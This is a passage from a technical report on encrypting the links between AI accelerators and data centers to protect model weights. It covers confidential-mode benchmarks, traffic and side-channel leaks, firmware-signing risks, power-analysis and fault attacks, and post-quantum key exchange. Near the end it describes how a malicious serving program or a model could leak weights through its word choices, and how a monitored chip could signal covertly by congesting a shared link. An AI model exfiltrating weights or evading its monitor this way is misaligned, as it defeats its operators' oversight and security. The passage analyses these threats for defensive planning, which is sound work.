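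If the hypothetical model stored two full activation vectors per layer, a 10,000-token prompt would produce a KV cache of 66 gigabytes. Many models store far less, so this estimate uses an eighth of that, or about 8 gigabytes. Spread over eight GPUs, that is about one gigabyte for each GPU to send. A direct transfer takes about a hundredth of a second if each GPU has its own 800-gigabit card. A transfer through the processors takes at least a tenth of a second.

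A user might not notice that delay once, but a busy service makes these transfers constantly, and they compete with other traffic between the GPUs and the processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes split serving as harder to integrate in confidential mode but does not measure it. An operator can avoid the transfer by doing both jobs on the same GPUs, or keep it on encrypted NVLink by dividing one server's GPUs between the two jobs. Both options give up some of the flexibility that makes split serving attractive.

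TDISP, the standard that lets a virtual machine admit a device to its protected environment, could restore the direct route between the GPU and the network card. Both devices would need to support it, as would the processor and the drivers. The card would then be part of the trusted system, but it would still have to encrypt data for the network, because TDISP protects only the path inside the server.

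Another solution would keep the card outside the trusted system. The GPU could encrypt the data into a staging buffer in its own unprotected memory, and the card could read the ciphertext from there. Nvidia's current block on GPUDirect RDMA rules this out, even though the card would never have access to plaintext.

### Links between data centers

Fiber between data centers runs under streets and through other companies' buildings, so an attacker can tap it without entering either site. Encryption is easier to justify here than anywhere else on the network, and it adds little delay. Light takes about 200 microseconds to travel through 40 kilometers of fiber, so even an encryptor that took 10 microseconds would add only 5 percent.

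Nvidia's MetroX-3 XC connects InfiniBand networks up to 40 kilometers apart and encrypts the link between them. On Ethernet, operators can encrypt the link with MACsec on a direct fiber or with IPsec across other companies' networks.

The SL5 draft requires two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, which guards against a flaw or back door in one of them but doubles the number of encryptors. If two sites had to exchange the trillion-weight model's two terabytes of gradients in 10 seconds, they would need the full capacity of two 800-gigabit-per-second links in each direction. With two encryptors at each end of each link, they would need eight encryptors in total.

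Encryptors at the edge of a site protect data only on the fiber outside. They decrypt the data on arrival, and it then crosses the local network in plaintext unless something else protects it. Encryption in the accelerators would protect data along the whole path between them, and the edge encryptors would add further protection on the fiber.

Traffic between sites is also the easiest for an attacker to record and keep until a quantum computer can break the key agreement. The sites can avoid that risk by deriving their keys from a random secret that staff carry from one HSM to the other. MACsec supports this directly, since its session keys can depend only on an installed secret and AES. For connections that need public-key cryptography, the operator should choose equipment that supports ML-KEM.

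## What the encryption costs in practice

Confidential mode barely slows the calculations inside a Blackwell GPU, but it does slow data crossing a protected link. The total slowdown therefore depends on how often a program uses the links and how well its software handles the delays. In tests from 2026, some language-model servers lost about 1 percent of their throughput and others lost more than a third.

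The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Daniyal Khan, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai. They ran each test with and without protection on one physical server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and the Intel processor's protection of the virtual machine. The results therefore cover the whole protected system, including the processor's memory encryption, not just the links. Judging by its name, the company seems to have an interest in the outcome, and most of the other tests below come from Nvidia or from companies that sell confidential computing.

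### Loading a terabyte over PCIe

Without protection, data moved from the host to a B200 at 51.6 gigabytes per second. For protected transfers, the paper gives two rates: 3.5 gigabytes per second among its measurements and about 10 in its advice to operators. The difference matters when eight GPUs load the hypothetical one-terabyte model, 125 gigabytes each:

| PCIe transfer | Gigabytes per second | Time to load 125 gigabytes |
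|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 51.6 | 2.4 seconds |
| Protected, higher rate | 10 | 12.5 seconds |
| Protected, lower rate | 3.5 | 36 seconds |

These times apply if the eight transfers don't slow each other down. If all the GPUs had to share 10 gigabytes per second, loading would take 100 seconds.

The higher rate looks more typical. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured 11.3 gigabytes per second on a protected B300. The type of memory may explain some of the variation. Verma and Drean got 4 to 11 gigabytes per second from pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that a GPU can fetch data from it directly. Ordinary memory, which is normally slower, reached 15. A confidential GPU can't fetch data from private memory, so pinning no longer serves its purpose.

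The main limit on transfer speed was the small number of secure copy channels available to each context (a program's session with the GPU), not encryption speed. When Yin and Wang ran several processes, each with its own context, the rate rose to 34 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 125 gigabytes would load in less than 4 seconds. Switching off all the processor's AES instructions cut two-way traffic from 40 to 5.5 gigabytes per second, but switching off just the widest and fastest of them reduced it by only 3.4 percent, so the processor had some encryption capacity to spare.

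Poorly adapted software can waste far more time. With the default loader in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, a 63-gigabyte model took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode. That is 0.2 gigabytes per second, about a fiftieth of what the protected link could carry. Yin and Wang cut the time to 8.4 seconds by loading through eight contexts opened in advance. Both times come from protected runs, although their abstract presents the 34-fold difference as a slowdown from confidential computing.

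### Encrypting before the GPU asks

A model that doesn't fit in GPU memory has to keep moving weights over PCIe while it runs. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a 132-gigabyte model on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88 percent because the GPU sat idle while the CPU encrypted the next weights.

PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts them ahead of time. The order of a model's layers is easy to predict, but the nonces make this harder. The two ends use a count of transfers as the nonce, so the software has to guess each block's place in the sequence as well. Suppose it has encrypted block A for transfer 1 and block C for transfer 3, and the program requests C first:

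1. PipeLLM holds C back.
2. The program requests A, and PipeLLM sends it as transfer 1.
3. PipeLLM sends one byte of dummy data as transfer 2.
4. It sends C as transfer 3.

The change of order doesn't affect the program, because it waits for the whole batch before continuing. If the count has already passed the number PipeLLM assigned to a block, the software discards the ciphertext and encrypts the block again.

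Discarding ciphertext could result in two different messages being encrypted with the same nonce, which would expose them to the XOR attack. PipeLLM therefore keeps each guessed ciphertext in private memory until it has confirmed the guess, so an eavesdropper never gets both ciphertexts. It also write-protects the original data so that it can detect any change made after encryption.

With these methods, Tan and colleagues reduced the loss to less than 19.6 percent across models with 13 billion to 175 billion weights. Newer GPUs have more memory, so they swap weights less often, but servers still move users' KV caches between host and GPU. When Yin and Wang tested this on a B300, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

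### Twelve microseconds per command

Even when all the data stay on the GPU, the host has to submit commands to run kernels, which are small GPU programs that each do one step, such as a multiplication. Khan and colleagues found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each submission.

The estimate of 12 microseconds of extra time per submission was tested on a model with 9 billion weights that served eight requests at once on one GPU. Each step produced one token per request and took about 185 submissions, so the expected delay was 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose by about that much, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. The encryption library used only 0.5 percent of the processor's time, so most of the delay comes from preparing and handing over commands.

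The usual remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that the GPU replays after one command. In a small test with nine operations per step, a graph cut the time with protection on from 173 to 45 microseconds. The 9-billion-weight model already used graphs, but vLLM splits them at every attention layer, which is why so many submissions to the GPU remained.

Verma and Drean measured a larger delay on the B300, where one launch took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. The overhead roughly doubled when they switched from Blackwell's single-GPU mode to its multi-GPU mode, and they couldn't explain why.

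### What NVLink loses

A reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* promised that encryption would not degrade NVLink's performance. The tests on four B200s found a moderate loss of bandwidth and a large increase in delay for small writes:

| NVLink test | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
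| Writes by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by computing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

Khan and colleagues list a 10 percent loss for both collective operations, but their bandwidth figures work out to losses of 16 and 13 percent. The figures in the first four rows are probably sums over all 12 sender-receiver pairs, since four B200s can't send 9,000 gigabytes per second between them. If so, reads by the copy engines average about 670 gigabytes per second per pair with protection and 760 without.

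Authentication tags could account for much of the lost bandwidth. One 16-byte tag for every 128 bytes of data would use 11 percent of the link's bandwidth, although Nvidia doesn't appear to have published NVLink's encrypted packet format.

Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to small exchanges between Blackwell GPUs. It added nearly as much, 9 to 13 microseconds, between Hopper GPUs, whose NVLink traffic isn't encrypted, so the cipher probably doesn't cause the delay. Verma and Drean suspect a fixed setup time in Nvidia's closed firmware.

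Yin and Wang measured a transfer rate of 510 gigabytes per second between two B300 GPUs in a confidential virtual machine, but they had no unprotected run for comparison. Their virtual machine used only two of the server's eight GPUs, a setup that Nvidia's guide for confidential containers doesn't support.

### Two kinds of cost

Khan and colleagues explain their results with two costs, one for each operation the host submits and one for each byte the GPUs encrypt:

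extra time per step = (host submissions × 12 microseconds) + (NVLink bytes × extra time per byte)

The first overhead doesn't depend on how many requests share a step. The 185 submissions add 2.2 milliseconds, which lengthens a 4.5-millisecond step by about half but a 22-millisecond step by only a tenth. Serving more requests together therefore reduces the time that protection adds per token.

The second overhead grows with the traffic. For a 10,000-token prompt to the hypothetical trillion-weight model, with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, the all-reduces take at least 127 milliseconds without protection. An 11 to 18 percent loss of bandwidth adds 16 to 28 milliseconds. Batching doesn't spread this overhead across prompts, because each additional prompt adds its own traffic.

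The formula leaves out the delay that encryption adds to each small exchange between GPUs. The trillion-weight model needs 200 all-reduces per token, so a delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on each would add 2 to 3 milliseconds per token. A model that produced 50 tokens per second would slow to about 44 or 45. But Khan and colleagues measured no slowdown when eight GPUs served one request at a time, where this delay should be easiest to detect. Well-tuned software apparently avoids or hides most of it.

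### Why some servers lose 40 percent

When software serves a model, the CPU normally reads back the previous token and prepares the next step while the GPU computes the current token. In confidential mode, the token returns through a staging buffer, and the program can't continue until the transfer finishes, so the CPU prepares the next step late and the GPU has to wait.

Khan and colleagues measured the effect of confidential mode using an unmodified version of SGLang and a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 39 percent, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The GPU's power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was idle more of the time. By these figures, the GPU used 29 percent more energy per token, although Khan and colleagues conclude that confidential mode doesn't affect energy draw.

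The best remedy is to move the read-back to a separate processor thread so the main program can continue. With this change and a few others, a model with 72 billion weights lost less than 1 percent under most of the loads tested, but 6.5 percent with one combination of prompt and answer lengths. Comparing these results with the 39 percent loss somewhat overstates the patches' benefit, because the larger model does more computation per step. In a more direct test, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

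The paper's headline figure of 1 to 3 percent is also based on a test of MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. It served 32 requests at once, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. The loss was 2.8 and 3.6 percent in two sets of repeated runs on eight GPUs, and 1.5 percent on four GPUs. Single runs of the eight-GPU test ranged from 1.1 to 4.8 percent, so differences of a point or two mean little. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss was 14 percent, because the GPUs spent a larger share of their time processing prompts.

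An operator who can't patch the software can turn the overlap off. On a B300, this raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 for an unprotected server with overlap. Yin and Wang also tried a separate thread, which raised throughput for 512 requests from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. They say the thread closed up to 92 percent of the gap, but in these figures it reached 92 percent of the unprotected speed and closed only about half the gap.

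### Tensor parallelism and long prompts

With tensor parallelism, a longer prompt creates more traffic to encrypt. Khan and colleagues compared it with an arrangement in which each GPU did the attention calculations for its own requests and only the experts' traffic crossed NVLink:

| Prompt length in tokens | Loss with tensor parallelism (MiniMax-M2.7) | Loss without it (Qwen3.5-397B) |
|---|---|---|
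| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

Without tensor parallelism, most of the cost is fixed, and longer computations dilute it.

The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ, one ran on four GPUs and the other on eight, and the answers were only 256 tokens long. When MiniMax wrote 2,048-token answers on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, it had no measurable loss in performance, even with 32,000-token prompts. Generating each new token requires little NVLink traffic, so a long answer can offset the penalty from processing a long prompt. The penalty matters most for jobs with long inputs and short outputs, such as classifying long documents.

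Using fewer GPUs per copy of a model also reduces the slowdown. With unpatched vLLM and a single request, Verma and Drean found that Kimi K2.6 kept 59 percent of its unprotected throughput on four GPUs and 46 percent on eight.

### Training

Khan and colleagues report that training on eight GPUs costs 10 to 13 percent, and attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. This range leaves out one of their three tests:

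| Model and method | Unprotected step | Protected step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers, tensor parallelism | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| 43 billion weights, expert parallelism | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

Lost NVLink bandwidth can't fully explain the 8-bit result. Even if the GPUs did nothing but communicate, an 18 percent loss of bandwidth would lengthen each step by only 22 percent.

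Verma and Drean found larger slowdowns with different training software. Training all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model on eight B300s lost 21 percent of throughput. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, lost more, 30 percent, because it does less computation between commands. A smaller model on eight Hopper GPUs lost 18 percent with full training and 32 percent with LoRA, although Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink. Much of the slowdown in training therefore seems to come from commands and setup, which better software might reduce.

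### Nvidia's figures and a reported 61 percent loss

In July 2026, Nvidia published its own results for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with SGLang. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0 to 7.5 percent with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0 to 3.6 percent with 8,192-token prompts. Nvidia used patched software, so these losses are what a tuned server can achieve. It also ran the baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the loss might be larger relative to a fully tuned unprotected server.

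*Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, from gentic news, gives a much worse figure for the same model and software, a 61 percent loss, citing a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda. The article attributes the drop to the loss of multicast in confidential mode and says no software patch can fix it.

This is weak evidence. The site that first published the article, gentic.news, labels it AI-generated, and the article omits the number of GPUs, the load, the software version and whether 61 percent refers to throughput or delay. The number could still be a real measurement of unpatched software, since SGLang used to disable a fast routine when multicast was missing. But Nvidia's patched version lost at most 7.5 percent on the same model, which contradicts the claim that the loss is permanent.

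### Racks, networks and restarts

None of these tests covers more than eight GPUs, so they can't show how much encryption slows a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack. A collective operation there may involve nine times as many GPUs, and small delays on each exchange could add up.

The tests also didn't measure split serving or training across servers. These cases could have the highest overhead because the data detours through both hosts' processors.

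Nobody has published a time for the full start-up sequence either, from booting the machine and checking every chip to delivering the keys and loading the model. Nvidia points out that attestation normally happens once and doesn't delay individual requests, but doesn't say how long it takes. Yin and Wang needed 10 to 20 seconds to assign a group of GPUs to a virtual machine, before starting it. If the full sequence took ten minutes, a weekly restart to replace keys would take up only 0.1 percent of the server's time, but the delay could be serious for a service that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

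## What encrypted links still leave exposed

When an operator encrypts every link, an observer can still count and time the packets. The chips at each end have to hold the data in plaintext, and an attacker can store the ciphertext for years in case someone breaks the cryptography.

### Counting packets instead of reading them

With tensor parallelism across eight chips, each chip running the hypothetical trillion-weight model sends about 11.5 megabytes per prompt token. Someone who measures 23 gigabytes leaving one chip can work out that the prompt was about 2,000 tokens long. In training, the bursts of gradients show roughly how many weights the model has and how long each step takes.

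Expert parallelism leaks more information because the text determines which experts process each token, and therefore which chips receive packets. End-to-end encryption leaves the packets' destinations readable, so an attacker who controls a switch can record them. If the model is publicly available, the attacker could run suspected prompts through it and look for the same pattern. This is harder on a busy server, which processes many users' tokens together.

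Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, showed how revealing such patterns can be on two early generations of NVLink. They used a server with eight P100 GPUs and Google Cloud machines with eight V100s, and worked from two kinds of evidence. The first was contention, which a spy program measures by repeatedly sending the same amount of data over a link and timing each transfer. If 100 megabytes normally take 5 milliseconds on a 20-gigabyte-per-second link but now take 8, another program is using about 7.5 gigabytes per second. The second was the GPU's performance counters, some of which count all the bytes on a shared link, including other users'.

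When the spy and the victim shared a virtual machine, the researchers could tell which of 18 applications the victim was running, scoring 97.8 percent on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. They scored 91.6 percent when identifying which of 50 cartoon characters the 3D program Blender was drawing, and still over 88 percent when the spy was in a separate virtual machine on Google Cloud. The attack across virtual machines relied on the counters, which the spy could turn on by installing an older driver.

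None of these links was encrypted, but encryption alone would probably have changed little, because ciphertext takes as long to send as plaintext. Other parts of Nvidia's confidential mode help more. The mode turns off the performance counters, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, one customer gets all the GPUs and switches in the server, so no other customer's program shares the links. An operator with a compromised switch, or a technician with a tap, can still count packets directly. The defenses Zhang and colleagues suggest, restricting the counters and giving programs less precise clocks, don't prevent this.

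### What it costs to hide the pattern

Senders can hide how much real data they send by adding dummy data. For example, a server could pad every prompt to the next power of two in tokens. If prompt lengths are spread evenly between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, this adds a third to the traffic on average, and an observer learns only that the prompt fell in that range.

Hiding the destinations takes much more bandwidth. If each token goes to eight of 64 chips, the sender has to send dummy packets to the other 56. Each layer with experts then moves about 4 megabytes per token instead of half a megabyte.

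The most thorough way to hide traffic patterns is to send at a constant rate and fill every gap with dummy packets. If a B200 needs 100 gigabytes per second on average but constantly sends 900, eight of every nine packets are dummies, which use energy and switch capacity. A lower rate wastes less but delays bursts of real data. Constant-rate sending is hard to justify inside a rack, where the GPUs already lose 11 to 18 percent of their NVLink bandwidth to encryption. It makes more sense on a leased fiber between data centers, because the operator pays for the full capacity anyway and outsiders can reach the cable.

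### Plaintext in the accelerator's memory

An accelerator stores decrypted weights and activations in its attached memory. Whether it encrypts that memory depends on the product. Nvidia states in its August 2025 release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but the notes include no such statement about the H100 or B200.

The likely reason is that the RTX PRO 6000's memory is easier to probe. It sits in separate chips on the circuit board, where a technician could attach a probe like the one in TEE.fail. The H100 and B200 have their memory inside the GPU package, where it is much harder to reach. Buyers should assume that an H100 or B200 stores weights in plaintext and that the package is the main physical protection.

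Data can also remain in memory after a job ends. Nvidia's software clears the GPU before it removes a confidential virtual machine, and the GPU destroys its session keys when it resets. The customer has to trust that the clearing worked, even though the host can interfere with some of the unprotected signals that report it.

### Signed firmware and development modes

Anyone who steals Nvidia's firmware-signing key can write firmware that copies plaintext or link keys, and the GPU will accept it.

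Signing keys are sometimes stolen. In 2022, hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to pass off malware as Windows drivers. Those certificates were for Windows software, but the theft of a firmware-signing key would affect every GPU that accepts firmware signed with it.

Attestation would catch some malicious firmware. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with reference files that Nvidia also signs, so firmware from a thief who has only the firmware-signing key wouldn't match any of them. The check doesn't help if the thief can also sign reference files, or if a government orders Nvidia to sign both the firmware and the matching files. It could also fail if the malicious code replaces the part of the firmware that takes the measurements, because the replacement could report the values in a genuine reference file.

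An operator can reduce the risk by keeping its own list of approved firmware measurements and adding a new version only after testing it. A chip could also require signatures from both the operator and the manufacturer, so that neither could install firmware alone.

Attackers can also exploit debugging features. Confidential mode turns off the debugging port, but Nvidia also offers a development mode that encrypts traffic as usual and leaves the performance counters on. A GPU in this mode fails attestation. The driver normally refuses work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but development mode sets that mark automatically. A customer who skips attestation could therefore load a model onto a GPU whose counters a spy could read.

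### Measuring and disturbing the encryption circuits

A technician who can't read a key slot may be able to infer the key from the power that the AES circuit draws. Power use depends slightly on the bits a circuit is processing. The attacker usually knows the cipher's input, because in AES-GCM it is mostly a counter. The attack then works on one byte of the key at a time:

1. Record the power use for many packets.
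2. For each of the 256 possible values of the byte, predict how the power should vary from packet to packet.
3. Keep the value whose predictions fit the recordings best.

A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, so the attacker has to test only 8,192 values instead of 2<sup>256</sup>.

Changing keys every minute doesn't prevent this by itself, since a B200 can send about 420 billion packets in that time. Its many AES circuits make the measurement harder because they run at once and their power use blends together. A stronger defense is to split every secret value into random-looking parts, as OpenTitan's key manager does. Doing the same inside the AES circuits would make each circuit considerably larger, and a B200 needs about 56 of them.

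Other attackers disturb the chip instead of measuring it. A brief drop in voltage can make a circuit skip a step or produce a wrong result. If the drop stops the nonce counter from advancing, the chip encrypts two packets with the same nonce and exposes them to the XOR attack. If it disrupts the comparison of authentication tags, the receiver might accept a forged packet. Designers can add voltage sensors, keep two copies of the counter and check each tag twice. Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so its GPUs may not have all these defenses.

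### Programs that are allowed to send data

Encryption also can't stop a program from misusing a channel it has permission to use. Suppose a malicious inference server chooses between two equally good words once every ten tokens, and each choice encodes one bit. The answers look normal, but 2,560 tokens are enough to leak a 256-bit key. A service that produces a million tokens per second could leak the hypothetical one-terabyte model in about two and a half years.

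A limit on outgoing data slows this down, but a strict limit also restricts the service. RAND's suggested cap for a one-terabyte model is 1.6 kilobytes per second. At about four bytes per token, the whole site could send only 400 tokens per second, which might suit an internal research model but not a popular public one.

The model is less able to do this than the program that runs it, because a language model normally receives only text and can't read the memory that holds its weights. It would need help from software that can read that memory, which it might get, for example, if the operator let it write code that runs on the same accelerator. Attestation wouldn't show whether the model could find a flaw in that software.

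Programs can also communicate without sending each other any data. In *NVBleed*, a program on one GPU signaled to a program on another by alternately crowding their shared link and leaving it idle. The second program read the bits by timing its own transfers. The channel carried 70.6 kilobits per second, with errors in 4.8 percent of the bits. At that rate, sending a key would take about 4 milliseconds and sending a terabyte would take more than three and a half years.

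The forum proposal's monitored inference chip has a key only for its monitor. But if it shares a link with another chip, it could signal to a cooperating program there without any key, by delaying that chip's traffic. An operator can prevent this by giving the monitored chip its own physical link, or by assigning each chip fixed time slots so that one chip's traffic never delays another's.

### Recordings that a quantum computer could open

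An attacker who records a key exchange today might be able to break it later with a large quantum computer. Such a computer could work out a chip's secret number from its public number (6 from 8 in the earlier example), even for numbers of realistic size. The attacker could then recover the link key and decrypt all recorded traffic encrypted with it.

AES is much less vulnerable to quantum attack, since the best general attack on a 256-bit key still needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. The danger comes almost entirely from the public-key methods that deliver the AES keys. The NSA says attackers are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

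An attacker could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the key exchange. This is much more practical on some links than others. Recording everything one B200 can send over NVLink in a day would take 78 petabytes of storage, while recording the model as eight GPUs load it over PCIe takes only one terabyte, plus a few kilobytes for the key exchanges. The weights may be obsolete by the time such a quantum computer is available, but users' medical or legal documents could still be sensitive.

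The main defense is a quantum-resistant key exchange, which both ends have to support. SPDM has included ML-KEM and ML-DSA since version 1.4, but few HSMs have validated implementations of them, and Nvidia's white paper mentions only Diffie–Hellman for the session between driver and GPU. The extra data is no obstacle, since the largest version of ML-KEM adds about 3 kilobytes per exchange, or 226 megabytes for all 72,000 chips at the hypothetical site.

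Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because an attacker can't forge one until a powerful enough quantum computer exists. This may be why American agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems but until the end of 2031 to replace signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. But signatures can be harder to replace. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that firmware signatures and the hardware that checks them may be impossible to update after purchase. An accelerator bought in 2026 could still be in use when someone can forge its manufacturer's signature.

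New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The rule doesn't cover ordinary commercial data centers, but it gives chipmakers that want government customers a reason to add the algorithms.

### Weaknesses that AI found in 2026

AI systems have begun to find flaws in the mathematics of ciphers as well as in the software that uses them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an attack on a version of AES-128 weakened from ten rounds to seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> blocks of the attacker's choosing under one key. A B200 sending at full speed would need about 23 trillion years to transmit that many blocks. The full cipher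 remains unbroken, and accelerators that use 256-bit keys run AES with 14 rounds.

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), such a speedup is hard to verify because nobody can run the attack to see whether it recovers a key, as they could with one that takes hours. Anthropic also weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no deployed system uses.

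Anthropic's papers of November 30 are more relevant to future links because they concern the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The papers describe a quantum algorithm that would beat earlier attacks on sufficiently large versions of these problems. At the sizes in use, it is far slower than the known attacks, which are themselves impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, puts the number of quantum operations needed far above 2<sup>1000</sup>, even for the smallest versions. The algorithm's advantage over earlier attacks grows with a dimension that both standards fix at 256, so choosing a higher security level doesn't make the attack more practical.

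CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm but recommends continuing the move to these standards, because a quantum computer could break today's public-key methods with far less effort. NIST has also chosen HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup for key exchange (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from those in the lattice papers (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

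On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and urged a faster move to them. That move would replace public-key methods but leave AES in place. This suggests the weaknesses are in public-key cryptography, although neither company has confirmed it.

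| Algorithm | Use in protecting these links | What the public knew by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM and AES key wrap | Encrypting data and keys | Faster but impractical attack on a weakened AES-128; full AES unbroken |
| Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve signatures | Agreeing on keys and proving identity | A quantum computer could break them; nobody has said whether the undisclosed findings affect them |
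| RSA | Wrapping keys in some HSM services | The same, and AI has helped make the quantum attack more efficient |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Quantum-resistant replacements | New quantum attack, far too slow at the sizes in use; the undisclosed findings don't affect them |

The RSA improvement comes from a paper of November 23, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes.

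Therefore, no algorithm used on these links is publicly known to be affected by the undisclosed weaknesses. If the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, an attacker might be able to break recorded key exchanges without waiting for a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. They didn't specify whether this includes the links between accelerators.

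An operator can prepare for either kind of failure by using two key exchanges at once. The chip and the HSM agree on one secret with Diffie–Hellman and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to get the wrapping key. An attacker has to break both methods to recover that key. CIRG encourages such combinations and advises designers to make each algorithm quick to replace. On an accelerator, that favors implementing key agreement in firmware.
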